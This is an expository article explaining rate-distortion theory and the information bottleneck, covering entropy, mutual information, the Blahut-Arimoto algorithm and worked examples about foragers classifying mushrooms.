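# Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck as accounts of goal-relative representation

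## What do information, compression and relevance mean here?

Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck are mathematical theories of lossy compression. They specify which details a system with limited capacity should keep when it summarizes something, and which it can drop. Both grew out of information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting data. Researchers have since applied them to human perception, neural networks and agents that plan.

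*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), the paper that introduced the bottleneck, starts with the example of speech. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave, and according to the paper it loses nothing about the words and their meaning. That is slightly overstated, since tone of voice can turn a compliment into an insult. The transcript certainly loses the speaker's voice, so someone who only wants to know what was said can delete the recording, but someone who wants to identify the speaker should keep it. Whether the transcript is a good summary therefore depends on what it is for.

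Making this precise requires a way to measure how much a summary keeps, which is the easier part, and a way to state what it should keep.

### Measuring information in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded information theory by treating a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and only the suit matters. The four suits are equally likely, and two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the right one. For example, the first could ask whether the card is red and the second, if it is, whether it is a heart. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the suit carries 2 bits.

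When some outcomes are likelier than others, a clever questioner can do better. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, turn the same probabilities into a guessing game. Ask first whether it is A, then whether it is B, then whether it is C. Half the time one question is enough, and the average comes to 1.75 questions, against 2 for a player who splits the letters into pairs. That average equals the entropy of the source:

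H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

X is the source, the variable that a system represents, such as a stimulus or the state of the environment, and p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. The term log₂ (1/p(x)) measures how surprising a single outcome is, which is 1 bit for the letter A and 3 bits for the letter D. Entropy is the average surprise. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. Shannon noted that a machine that prints the digits of π has zero entropy, because a second machine could compute the same digits without receiving a message.

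Now suppose that a player glimpses the colour of the card but not the suit. Call what the player has T, for representation: the code that a system keeps in place of the source. Two suits remain possible, so 1 bit of uncertainty is left. This is the conditional entropy H(X|T), the average uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. The difference between the uncertainty before and after is the mutual information:

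I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

For the glimpsed colour, the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing either X or T reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount on average. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Shannon showed that counting how often a receiver gets the right answer does not measure information, because some answers are right by chance. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, and flips one digit in a hundred at random. About 990 digits per second arrive correctly, but the line transmits fewer than 990 bits per second because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise were so bad that the received digits had no connection with the sent ones, half would still match by chance. Counting matches would then give 500 bits per second, even though the receiver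 could do equally well by flipping a coin. The correct rate is the 1,000 bits sent per second minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about them, which gives 0 bits per second for the useless line and 919 for the slightly noisy one.

The last quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

Polyanskiy and Wu interpret the divergence as how much an observation changes a belief, where Q is the belief before the observation and P is the belief after it. Before the glimpse, each suit had probability 1/4. After a glimpse of red, hearts and diamonds have probability 1/2 each and the black suits have probability 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. A full view of the card gives 2 bits. The divergence between the new and old beliefs about X, averaged over the possible values of T, is again the mutual information.

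The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence is not a distance. Swapping them in the card example makes the result infinite, because the distribution now in the place of Q gives zero probability to black cards, which do turn up. The divergence is infinite whenever the belief in that place rules out something possible, but it stays finite if the belief is merely vague.

### What a summary can and cannot keep

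A code consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder assigns a representation t to each source value x. This assignment can be random, so in general the encoder is a set of probabilities p(t|x). The decoder turns t into a reconstruction of the source or into some other response.

In lossless coding, the decoder recovers the source exactly. Shannon's four letters can be coded losslessly by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Common letters get shorter codes, and the average length is 1.75 binary digits per letter. No lossless code for this source can have a shorter average, because its entropy is 1.75 bits. The saving comes entirely from predictability. Ordinary English is also quite predictable (Shannon estimated its redundancy at roughly half, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long), and a lossless code can exploit this without specifying which letters matter.

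Coding a source in fewer bits than its entropy must lose something, and is called lossy coding. This loss is often unavoidable. *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of Cover and Thomas's textbook, begins with the fact that an arbitrary real number takes infinitely many bits to write down, so every finite description of a continuous quantity is an approximation. To analyze lossy coding, we need a distortion, which measures how bad a given code or response is for a given source value, and the rate, I(X;T), which is the information that the representation T keeps about the source X. The rate can differ from the size of the code. An encoder that added a fair coin toss to every codeword would raise the entropy of T by 1 bit but leave the rate unchanged, because the toss has nothing to do with X.

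Two summaries with the same rate can differ in how useful they are for a given goal. If a game with the cards depends only on colour, then colour is the target variable, Y, which is the variable the representation should be informative about. A summary that records the colour has a rate of 1 bit and determines Y. A summary that records whether the suit is one of bridge's major suits (spades and hearts) or minor suits (diamonds and clubs) also has a rate of 1 bit, but it gives no information about colour, because each group contains one red suit and one black. Someone scoring a bridge contract would want this second summary, because tricks in the major suits are worth more.

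In all such cases the three variables form a chain, Y–X–T. The encoder sees only the source, so whatever T tells about Y has come through X. Tishby and colleagues stress that this is not a modelling assumption about the data. It follows from building T out of X and nothing else. From the chain follows the data processing inequality:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A summary T cannot contain more information about the target Y than its source X does. Once X is known, adding T does not reduce the uncertainty about Y. Removing X and keeping only T can only increase that uncertainty or leave it unchanged, so H(Y|T) is at least as large as H(Y|X). Subtracting each from H(Y) gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Shannon included a version of this result in an appendix, which states that no operation on a received signal, even an operation with random elements, can increase the signal's information about what was sent.

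The inequality concerns how much information is present, regardless of how hard it is to extract. People can still learn more from data by processing it, because processing can make the information easier to extract. For example, a transcript contains no more information about the words than the recording does, but it is much easier to use for most purposes.

Statisticians call a summary T a sufficient statistic if it loses no information about the target Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that once you know T, you can forget X. A complete copy of the source is always sufficient, but it compresses nothing. The useful case is the minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest summary that still loses no information about Y. It puts two source values in the same group exactly when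 they give the same probabilities for Y. In the colour game, the minimal sufficient statistic is the colour. A summary that distinguished hearts, diamonds and "black" would also be sufficient, but its rate would be 1.5 bits, half a bit more than necessary.

The target need not be a deterministic function of the source. Suppose that a red card wins a prize nine times in ten and a black card one time in ten, and let Y be whether the player wins. The minimal sufficient statistic is still the colour, at 1 bit, but the colour provides only about 0.53 bits of information about Y because the outcome depends partly on luck. A system with less than 1 bit of capacity must lose some of those 0.53 bits. Sufficient statistics cover only the case in which a system has enough capacity to keep all the relevant information, so a system with less needs a rule for what to discard.

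### How relevance entered the theory

Shannon wrote in 1948 that messages often refer to things in the world, but that these semantic aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a communication system has to work for every message someone might select. Weaver concluded in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, written for the book version of Shannon's theory, that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. He added that the engineering might still have a bearing on meaning.

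The exclusion works well for lossless coding, but lossy coding needs some view of what matters, and the last part of Shannon's 1948 paper outlined one. Anyone who sends a continuous signal wants it to arrive within a certain tolerance, so Shannon introduced a function that scores how undesirable it is to receive one signal when another was sent, and averaged it over all the pairs that occur. One such score is the squared error between the two signals. Another, for speech, is the share of words that the listener gets wrong. Shannon conceded that nobody could write this second score down explicitly, though enough experiments could in principle determine it. In 1959 he gave a full treatment of lossy coding with a "fidelity criterion". Its central concept is the rate-distortion function, the lowest rate at which a code can hold the average distortion to a given level.

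The theory takes the distortion function as given, and Tishby and colleagues objected to this forty years later. Choosing a distortion function means choosing which features of the signal count, so if the first choice is arbitrary, the second is too. In speech, the features that count depend on the structure of the auditory system and on the sounds a person heard early in life, so they thought it practically impossible to write down the correct function. They proposed defining relevance by a second variable, the target Y. Given the joint probabilities of X and Y, their method looks for the representation of X that keeps as much information about Y as possible at a given rate. For speech, Y might be the transcript, or the speaker's identity if that is the goal. For written text, it might be parts of speech for a grammar checker, or the dictionary senses of ambiguous words for a search engine.

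Somebody still has to judge what the representation is for, but they now do so by choosing Y instead of a distortion function. This is more convenient, because it is far easier to collect recordings with their transcripts than to score every possible distortion of a sound wave. The method does need the joint probabilities, which the 1999 paper assumes are known, leaving aside the problem of estimating them from a limited sample. Another drawback is that mutual information counts bits about Y regardless of their consequences, whereas a distortion function can penalise one mistake a thousand times as heavily as another. If a doctor's dictation software confuses "hypertension" with "hypotension", the error is small in bits but could seriously harm the patient.

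Both theories describe the best that any code could do for a stated purpose. The mathematics doesn't require a brain or a trained network to come close to that limit, so experiments are needed to find out whether real systems compress in this way. A further question is how much of the world an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of objectives, needs to represent. An agent that plans needs a world model, which is information that can be used to predict the effects of its actions, and it has limited room to store it. If the agent's objective determines what is relevant, its world model might resemble the transcript, which is excellent for one use but contains nothing else. Or a capable agent's objectives might require so many different facts that the only adequate summary is a description of the world in general.

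## How does rate-distortion theory decide what to keep?

Rate-distortion theory takes as given the source probabilities p(x) and a distortion d(x,t) for every pair of source value and representation. Once someone sets D, the highest average distortion they will accept, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all encoders p(t|x) with average distortion at most D

Rate-distortion theory minimizes the information that a code carries because the limit on distortion already guarantees that the code is good enough, as Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, a tutorial on the simplest case. Any further information about the source would use bits unnecessarily, so the best code leaves as much uncertainty as the limit allows. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity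 Criterion*, proved that no code within the distortion limit can have a rate below R(D), and that codes for sufficiently long blocks of source values come as close to it as desired.

### Four kinds of mushroom

Suppose four equally common types of mushroom grow in a wood, two edible and two poisonous. A forager who has to name every type without error needs 2 bits per mushroom. If the forager only has to decide whether to eat each mushroom, 1 bit is enough, because the decision doesn't require telling the two edible types apart, or the two poisonous ones.

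If one choice in ten can be wrong and all mistakes are equally bad, the rate drops to 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. Here h(0.1) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

In Krishnamachari's argument for this formula, the forager starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the mushroom is edible. After the code arrives, the forager is uncertain only about whether the code is wrong. If it is wrong at most 10% of the time, that uncertainty is at most h(0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the code has to supply at least 0.53 bits. The code can reach this minimum only if errors are equally likely whether it means "eat" or "avoid", because any hint about where the errors lie is information the forager doesn't need.

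Tolerating errors in a tenth of cases therefore saves nearly half the bits. Most of the saving comes early. Raising the error rate from 0 to 1% saves 0.08 bits, while raising it from 40% to 41% saves less than 0.006. At 50% the rate reaches zero, because a forager who avoids every mushroom without looking is wrong half the time.

### The exponential solution

This shortcut depends on there being only two answers and one kind of mistake. The general method puts a price on distortion and looks for the encoder that minimizes

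I(X;T) + β × (average distortion)

where β is the trade-off parameter. At β = 0 distortion costs nothing, so the best code keeps nothing. As β grows, it becomes worth paying for finer distinctions. The algebra is tidier with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and β is in these natural units below.

Tishby and colleagues derive the solution with calculus, but the idea is simple. The rate is the average of ln (p(t|x)/p(t)), where p(t) is how often the code uses t overall. This logarithm is the information cost of using t for x, and it is high when t is an unusual representation that x makes much more likely. Now imagine shifting a little probability, for one source value x, from one representation to another. (The shift also changes p(t) slightly, but the effect of this on the rate cancels out.) If the encoder is already optimal, no such shift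 can lower the total, so the sum

ln (p(t|x)/p(t)) + βd(x,t)

must be the same for every t that the code uses for that x. Writing this constant as −ln Z(x) and solving for the encoder gives

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−βd(x,t)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The encoder begins with the overall frequencies p(t) and cuts each one down exponentially according to how costly t would be for this particular x. Futrell (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*, uses the same equation with actions in place of codewords, and interprets the factor p(t) as habit: an agent short of capacity falls back on what it usually does.

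The formula also explains why the forager can stop distinguishing the two edible types. The source value x enters only through its distortions, so two source values with the same distortion for every t get the same encoder probabilities, without a separate rule for merging them.

The parameter β also determines the slope of the curve R(D), which is −β. At the optimum, a small change to the code that lowers the average distortion must raise the rate by β times as much, since otherwise the change, or its reverse, would lower the total. So β is the number of nats it takes to remove one more unit of distortion. When two answers are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally bad, Krishnamachari's formula for β, in bits, is log₂ ((1 − D)/D). At an error rate of 10%, β is 3.2 bits per unit, so getting from 10% down to 9% takes about 0.03 bits. β rises without limit as the error rate approaches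 zero.

### Finding the best code step by step

The exponential formula is not yet an answer, because p(t) on the right-hand side depends on the encoder on the left. Blahut and Arimoto, who published independently in 1972, found a way around this. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the overall frequencies p(t), for example by making them all equal.
2. For every source value x, compute p(t|x) from the exponential formula.
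3. Compute the frequencies that this encoder actually produces, p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x).
4. Go back to step 2 with the new frequencies, and stop when the rate no longer changes.

Steps 2 and 3 each minimize the same total with the other half of the problem held fixed, so the total never goes up, and it converges to the minimum. One run gives one point on the R(D) curve, and repeating it for many values of β traces out the rest. In Krishnamachari's runs on a biased binary source, the algorithm typically reached the limit of the computer's precision in 20 to 50 rounds.

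The algorithm has two limitations. Tishby and colleagues point out that it finds the best way of assigning source values to a given set of representations, but does not look for better representations. If the forager's options are eating and avoiding, the algorithm cannot add a third, such as taking a cautious nibble. The second limitation is more fundamental. Huffmann and Boche (2025), in *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions*, proved that although a computer can usually calculate R(D), no algorithm can find the code that attains it, and so determine which information to keep, in every case, even for simple distortion measures. Part of the difficulty is that several codes can be optimal, and there is no general test for whether an approximate code is close to one of them.

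### When some mistakes cost more than others

The derivation allows distortion to be any loss, not only a measure of how much a copy resembles the original. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2015) defines it for an agent that collects rewards as the reward the agent could have had by perceiving its situation correctly, minus the reward it gets by acting on what it perceived. This is ordinary utility with the sign reversed and the best case set to zero. Defining distortion this way also lets researchers treat a whole policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, as a code with a limited rate, as *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes.

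Changing the goal changes the losses, which changes the code. According to IEEE's overview *Rate-distortion*, image codes that minimize squared error at low rates produce blurry images, because squared error poorly matches what people notice. Measures closer to human judgment give sharper images with a somewhat larger squared error.

In the wood, suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom has a distortion of 10, refusing an edible one has a distortion of 1, and correct choices have none. Set β = 1 and start the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with eating and avoiding equally frequent. In the first round, the forager eats 73% of the edible mushrooms and about one in 22,000 of the poisonous ones. Eating now makes up only 37% of all responses. Because it is less frequent, it takes more bits, so in the next round the forager eats only 61% of the edible mushrooms. That share falls to 54%, then 50%, and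 settles at 42% by the twelfth round. By then the forager eats about one in 83,000 of the poisonous mushrooms, and the rate is about 0.25 bits.

The table gives the optimal code at four values of β. The forager eats practically no poisonous mushrooms at any of them.

| β | Edible mushrooms eaten | Rate (bits) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
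| 5 | 99% | 0.97 | 0.003 |

In the first row, the forager avoids everything and keeps no information about the mushrooms at all. This goes on until β reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Huffmann and Boche state the general test, which goes back to textbooks by Gallager and Berger. An optimal code leaves a response t unused as long as

Σ p(x) exp(−βd(x,t)) / Z(x) ≤ 1

and for every response it does use, the sum is exactly 1. If the forager always avoids, Z(x) is e^(−β) for edible mushrooms and 1 for poisonous ones, so for eating the sum is ½(e^β + e^(−10β)). The second term is tiny by the time it matters, and the sum passes 1 when e^β is almost exactly 2.

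The threshold also has a more intuitive explanation. The forager starts at fifty-fifty and must become nearly certain that a mushroom is edible to eat it safely, which takes 1 bit of information, or ln 2 nats. The meal saves 1 unit of loss. When β is below ln 2, a unit of loss is worth less than a bit, so the meal isn't worth the attention it takes. Edible mushrooms still matter to such a forager, but too little to justify gathering the information.

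The row for β = 1 shows that when limited capacity makes some errors unavoidable, the optimal code mostly makes the ones with the smaller loss. At the same quarter of a bit, the best code for a forager whose mistakes are all equally bad gets 21.5% of the mushrooms wrong, divided evenly between the edible and the poisonous. The code for unequal losses gets 29% wrong, but practically all of its mistakes are refusals of good food, and its average loss is 0.29. If the forager used the equal-loss code in a wood where eating a poisonous mushroom carries a loss of 10, the average loss would be about 1.2, which is worse than never eating anything.

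The losses are reversed if the forager is starving and the poison causes only a mild stomach ache. Refusing food now has a loss of 10 and eating poison a loss of 1. The mathematics is the same with the labels swapped, so the forager eats nearly every edible mushroom and rejects 42% of the poisonous ones, again at 0.25 bits. The two foragers would disagree about more than half of the mushrooms, even though the wood and the rate are the same. Knowing only the wood and the forager's capacity is therefore not enough to predict what its representation contains.

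Rate-distortion theory requires the table of losses. When nobody can write one down, the information bottleneck can derive the distortion from a target variable.

### What happens when the world gets more complicated

If the wood had 400 equally common types of mushroom instead of four, and half were edible, naming the type would take 8.6 bits instead of 2. Choosing correctly between eating and avoiding would still take 1 bit.

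In the published version of *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) asked whether this contrast holds in general. They modelled an environment as N equally likely states, with a penalty for mistaking each state for each other state. They drew the penalties at random, some from an exponential distribution and some from a lognormal one, which occasionally produces very large penalties. They used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute R(D) for environments of increasing size. The results depended on what they call the minimal confound, the smallest penalty for any mistake.

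If an organism tolerates an average distortion above the minimal confound, the rate levels off as the number of states N grows, because harmless substitutes accumulate as fast as new states do. Suppose the least harmful mistakes cause almost no distortion and the organism accepts 1% of the average distortion from random guessing. If distortions are exponentially distributed, about one state in a hundred is then an acceptable substitute for any given state. A code that picks among these substitutes at random needs at most log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.6, whether there are a thousand states or a million. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1% raises this ceiling to about 10 bits. The best codes in the simulations needed considerably fewer bits. Occasional enormous penalties did not affect the levelling off, because a code with enough harmless confusions available can avoid the disastrous ones.

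Below the minimal confound, substitutes no longer help, because even the cheapest mistake costs more than the organism can afford on average. An organism that tolerates half the minimal confound, for example, can be wrong at most half the time, and has to identify the state exactly in all other cases. Marzen and DeDeo proved that, for large N, the rate then lies between two bounds:

(1 − D/d_min) log₂ N ≤ R(D) ≤ (1 − D/d_avg) log₂ N

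d_min is the minimal confound, and d_avg is the average distortion from a mistake. The lower bound comes from an easier world in which every mistake has distortion d_min. The upper bound comes from a crude code that identifies the state correctly with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If the distortions from mistakes start at 1 and average 2, an organism that tolerates an average distortion of 0.5 needs roughly 5 to 7.5 bits for a thousand states and 10 to 15 bits for a million. The number of bits grows slowly, by less than one each time the number of states doubles, but it never stops growing.

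Marzen and DeDeo also predict how perception evolves. Suppose that perceptual errors and the bits used for perception both reduce an organism's fitness, and that the environment gets more complex faster than nervous systems get more efficient. Any species that perceives more finely than the minimal confound will gradually lose its advantage, because its fitness penalty keeps rising while that of less discriminating competitors stays flat. Marzen and DeDeo therefore expect perception to settle near the point where an organism can barely make the least important distinctions, which they call "poised perception". A predator, for example, should learn to tell toxic prey from harmless prey but should be poor at telling one toxic species from another.

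That prediction is untested in the paper, which contains only proofs and simulations. It also relies on environments without much structure, where a new state probably has nearly the same consequences as some old one. The results survived when Marzen and DeDeo introduced mild correlations between the losses. But they also give a counterexample, in which the organism tracks a continuous quantity, such as a distance with a bell-shaped distribution, and the loss is the square of the error. Doubling the spread of the distance then adds 1 bit to the rate at any fixed distortion, as long as the organism tracks the distance at all. So a richer world requires a richer representation only if the new states call for new distinctions, and how many they call for depends on the losses.

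### What the rate leaves out

R(D) is a limit for long blocks, and short codes can need a much higher rate. Suppose the forager can store only one binary digit for every two mushrooms and all mistakes are equally bad. Krishnamachari shows that the best strategy is to record the verdict on the first mushroom and guess the second. This gets 25% wrong at half a bit per mushroom, whereas the theoretical limit for 25% errors is 0.19 bits. The gap closes slowly as the blocks get longer. For a source with unequal probabilities, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the block length, so making it ten times smaller takes blocks a hundred times longer.

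Longer blocks can also require enormous amounts of memory and computing time. The obvious way to code a block is to keep a list of representative blocks and transmit the number of the closest one. For 100 mushrooms with 10% errors, the list would need about 10¹⁶ entries, and the encoder would have to search it for every block. *Sparse Regression Codes* (2019), a monograph on codes with much more compact lists, notes that the optimal encoder for them still takes time that grows exponentially with block length. *Lossy Compression in Near-Linear Time via Efficient Random Codebooks and Databases* (2009) describes encoder complexity as the main difficulty in designing good lossy compressors. But *Polar Codes are Optimal for Lossy Source Coding* (2009) presents a code for binary sources that approaches R(D) with encoding time proportional to only N log N for a block of length N. Slow and fast methods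 can have the same rate, so the rate doesn't measure how much computation the encoding takes.

The rate measures how much information the final response carries about the source. This is a lower limit on what the system had to take in, so a system with a low rate may still have processed a lot of information. A forager who identified every mushroom perfectly, and then used a weighted die to decide whether to eat the edible ones, could behave exactly like the forager at 0.25 bits.

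A low-rate representation can be extremely hard to compute. Whether a chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw with best play is at most 1.6 bits of information about the position, but working it out can take a huge search. Whether a particular square holds a white pawn, a black pawn or no pawn is also at most 1.6 bits, and you can see it at a glance.

Some cognitive scientists nevertheless use mutual information as a measure of mental effort, and Futrell collects the arguments for doing so. If an agent draws candidate actions from its habits and checks each against the situation, the number of draws increases with the mutual information between situations and actions. Mutual information also reflects how many bits it takes to store or learn a policy. Experiments support the measure too, since the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options,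 as it should if they process bits at a steady rate.

These arguments are reasonable for choices like pressing the right button out of eight, where the person can see at once which button is right and only has to select it. They are much weaker for the chess position, because the hard part there is checking, and the argument from search doesn't account for that. Marzen and DeDeo concede a similar limitation in their own model, which treats perception as looking up an entry in a table and so leaves out the resources needed to process the information.

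## What changes when relevance is defined by a target variable?

A biologist who wants to know which features of a protein's sequence determine its shape cannot say in advance how much losing each feature would matter. Tishby and colleagues saw this difficulty in choosing a distortion function. But the biologist has a database of sequences with their measured shapes, and the information bottleneck derives the distortion from such paired data.

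### How the distortion emerges

The method looks for the encoder p(t|x) that minimizes

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The objective still penalizes the rate I(X;T), but the information about the target, I(T;Y), replaces the average distortion, with a minus sign because more of it is better. The trade-off parameter β now has no units. It is the number of bits of rate that one bit of information about the target offsets in the objective.

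Every encoder can lose some of the information that the source has about the target, and the loss has a simple form:

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))

Here p(y|x) is the best prediction of the target for someone who sees the source, and p(y|t) is the best prediction for someone who sees only the code. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are. The encoder has no influence on I(X;Y), so minimizing the bottleneck objective amounts to minimizing

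I(X;T) + β × (average divergence)

This is the rate-distortion problem again, with the divergence as the distortion. Tishby and colleagues emphasize that this distortion follows from the decision to measure relevance as information about Y and is not a separate assumption.

There is one complication. The distortion depends on p(y|t), which depends on the encoder, so changing the encoder also changes the distortion. Fortunately, p(y|t) is already the prediction with the lowest average divergence for the source values that share the code t, so a tiny change in it has no first-order effect on the total. The exponential solution therefore still holds, and two more equations fix the other unknowns:

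p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−βD(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x)

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

Both sums run over x, and the divergence in the exponent is measured in nats. The last equation sets each code's prediction to the average over the source values that map to it, so the predictions match the actual frequencies.

The code for a source value x depends on x only through p(y|x), so two source values that give the same distribution over the target always get the same code. *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (2026) gives a simple example in which X takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and Y is a noisy measurement of X's absolute value. The optimal encoder treats 1 and −1 identically, and also 2 and −2, because the sign of X doesn't affect Y.

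### Which mushrooms make people ill?

Suppose the forager's four types of mushroom are equally common and make people ill with probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The target Y is whether the eater falls ill. Half of all mushrooms cause illness, so Y has an entropy of 1 bit. Identifying the exact type takes 2 bits and provides about 0.64 bits of information on illness, leaving about 0.36 bits of uncertainty.

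A forager limited to 1 bit could sort the four types into two pairs. The three ways of pairing them have the same rate but give different amounts of information about illness. Pairing the types with similar illness probabilities (0 with 0.2, and 0.8 with 1) produces groups with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the group gives 0.53 bits about illness. Pairing 0 with 0.8 and 0.2 with 1 produces groups at 0.4 and 0.6, and only 0.03 bits. Pairing 0 with 1 and 0.2 with 0.8 gives no information, because both groups then cause illness half the time.

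The divergence explains why merging neighbours loses little information about illness. Treating the harmless type as if it had an illness probability of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.15 bits, and treating the 0.2 type that way gives 0.06. By symmetry, the two dangerous types give the same values, so the average is 0.11 bits, which equals the drop from 0.64 to 0.53. The first bit about the mushroom therefore provides 0.53 bits about illness, and the second adds only 0.11.

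### Solving the equations

Each of the three equations needs the results of the others. Tishby and colleagues solve them by extending the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with one more step:

1. Start with some encoder p(t|x).
2. Compute how often it uses each code, p(t), and what each code predicts, p(y|t).
3. Compute the divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|t) for every x and t.
4. Compute a new encoder from the exponential formula, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

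Suppose β = 3 and the algorithm starts with a poor pairing, 0 with 0.8 and 0.2 with 1. The code for the safer group initially predicts illness with probability 0.4. The 0.2 type is closer to 0.4 than to 0.6, so it mostly moves into this group, and the 0.8 type mostly moves out. That lowers the prediction to 0.31, which makes the next round of sorting sharper. The prediction then falls to 0.20, 0.13 and 0.11, and settles at 0.107, with neighbouring types almost always grouped together. Unlike the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, this algorithm improves the representations themselves.

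However, the algorithm may stop at a poor solution. If it starts with the extremes paired, both codes predict illness with probability 0.5, so every type is equally far from both. The next encoder, like every later one, then assigns codes independently of the source. In rate-distortion theory, the average distortion is linear in the encoder's probabilities and the rate is convex (bowl-shaped), so any local minimum of the total is also the lowest point overall. The bottleneck objective subtracts one convex function, βI(T;Y), from another, so it can have several local minima. Tishby and colleagues proved that their iteration converges, but not that it finds the lowest of these. In practice, people run it from several starting points.

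For photographs or sentences nobody has the full table of p(x,y), so researchers train neural networks on an approximate version of the objective instead.

### When new distinctions appear

At β = 0 the best code puts everything in one group. In fact this remains true up to β = 1 for any data, as Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, point out. By the data processing inequality, a code cannot contain more information about Y than about X, so a bit about the target always costs at least one bit of rate. (Tishby and his co-authors described the curve of I(T;Y) against I(X;T) as starting with infinite slope, which this inequality rules out. The slope at any point is 1/β, and it never exceeds 1.)

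For the mushrooms, the optimal codes are as follows:

| β | Rate (bits) | Information about illness (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| no limit | 2 | 0.64 |

When β is below about 1.47, the code keeps no information. Above that value, it begins to separate the two safer types from the two more dangerous ones. It then hardly changes until β reaches about 6.6, where it begins to give the harmless type and the always-harmful type their own codes.

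Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived a general formula for these thresholds. It uses ρ, the highest correlation between source and target that can be achieved by assigning a numerical score to each source value and each target value. A code that ignores the source stops being stable at β = 1/ρ². In the mushroom example, ρ² is 0.68, so the threshold is 1.47. Later thresholds follow the same rule, with the correlation measured among the source values that still share a code. Strong regularities in the data therefore enter the code before weak ones. Wu and Fischer used the formula to predict when networks trained on images of handwritten digits would begin to distinguish particular digits.

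Their formula concerns small changes to an existing code, and a large change can be worthwhile at a lower β. In the two-group code, separating the harmless type from its neighbour takes 1 more bit and recovers the 0.15 bits that merging loses. This is worthwhile once β exceeds 1/0.15, or about 6.6, but splitting the group gradually is only worthwhile from β = 9. At β = 8, the algorithm can therefore stay at the two-group code indefinitely even though a better code exists.

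As β grows without limit, the code approaches the minimal sufficient statistic, which here keeps all four types separate because each has a different illness probability.

Sometimes β cannot select a compromise. Suppose two types are always harmless and two always harmful. Each bit of information about illness then requires exactly one bit of rate, until the forager knows everything relevant. For β below 1 the best code keeps nothing, for β above 1 it keeps the full bit, and at β = 1 all the compromises score equally well. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, explains that the objective with β matches the original problem of keeping the most information about Y at a given rate only if the curve of information against rate has no straight stretches. Where the curve is straight, a modified objective, such as one that penalizes the square of the rate, can select the points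 in between.

### The Gaussian case

For most data, the bottleneck problem can only be solved numerically. Chechik and colleagues found an exact solution for the case where X and Y are lists of numbers that are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of these numbers follows a bell curve. The best encoder is then a noisy linear projection, which computes certain weighted sums of the numbers in X and adds random noise to each.

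Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the space of measurements. For each direction, let λ be the share of the source's variance along it that remains once Y is known. If λ = 0, the target determines the source along that direction, and if λ = 1, the two are unrelated. The direction enters the code when β reaches 1/(1 − λ). In one example from the paper, λ is 0.95 for the only direction related to Y, so the threshold is 20, and at β = 15 the best code still contains nothing. The threshold doesn't depend on the total variance along a direction, so even a measurement that varies widely stays out of the code if it is unrelated to Y.

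Statisticians had used the same directions since the 1930s in canonical correlation analysis, a method for finding linear relations between two sets of measurements. The bottleneck also determines how many directions to keep and how precisely to record each one.

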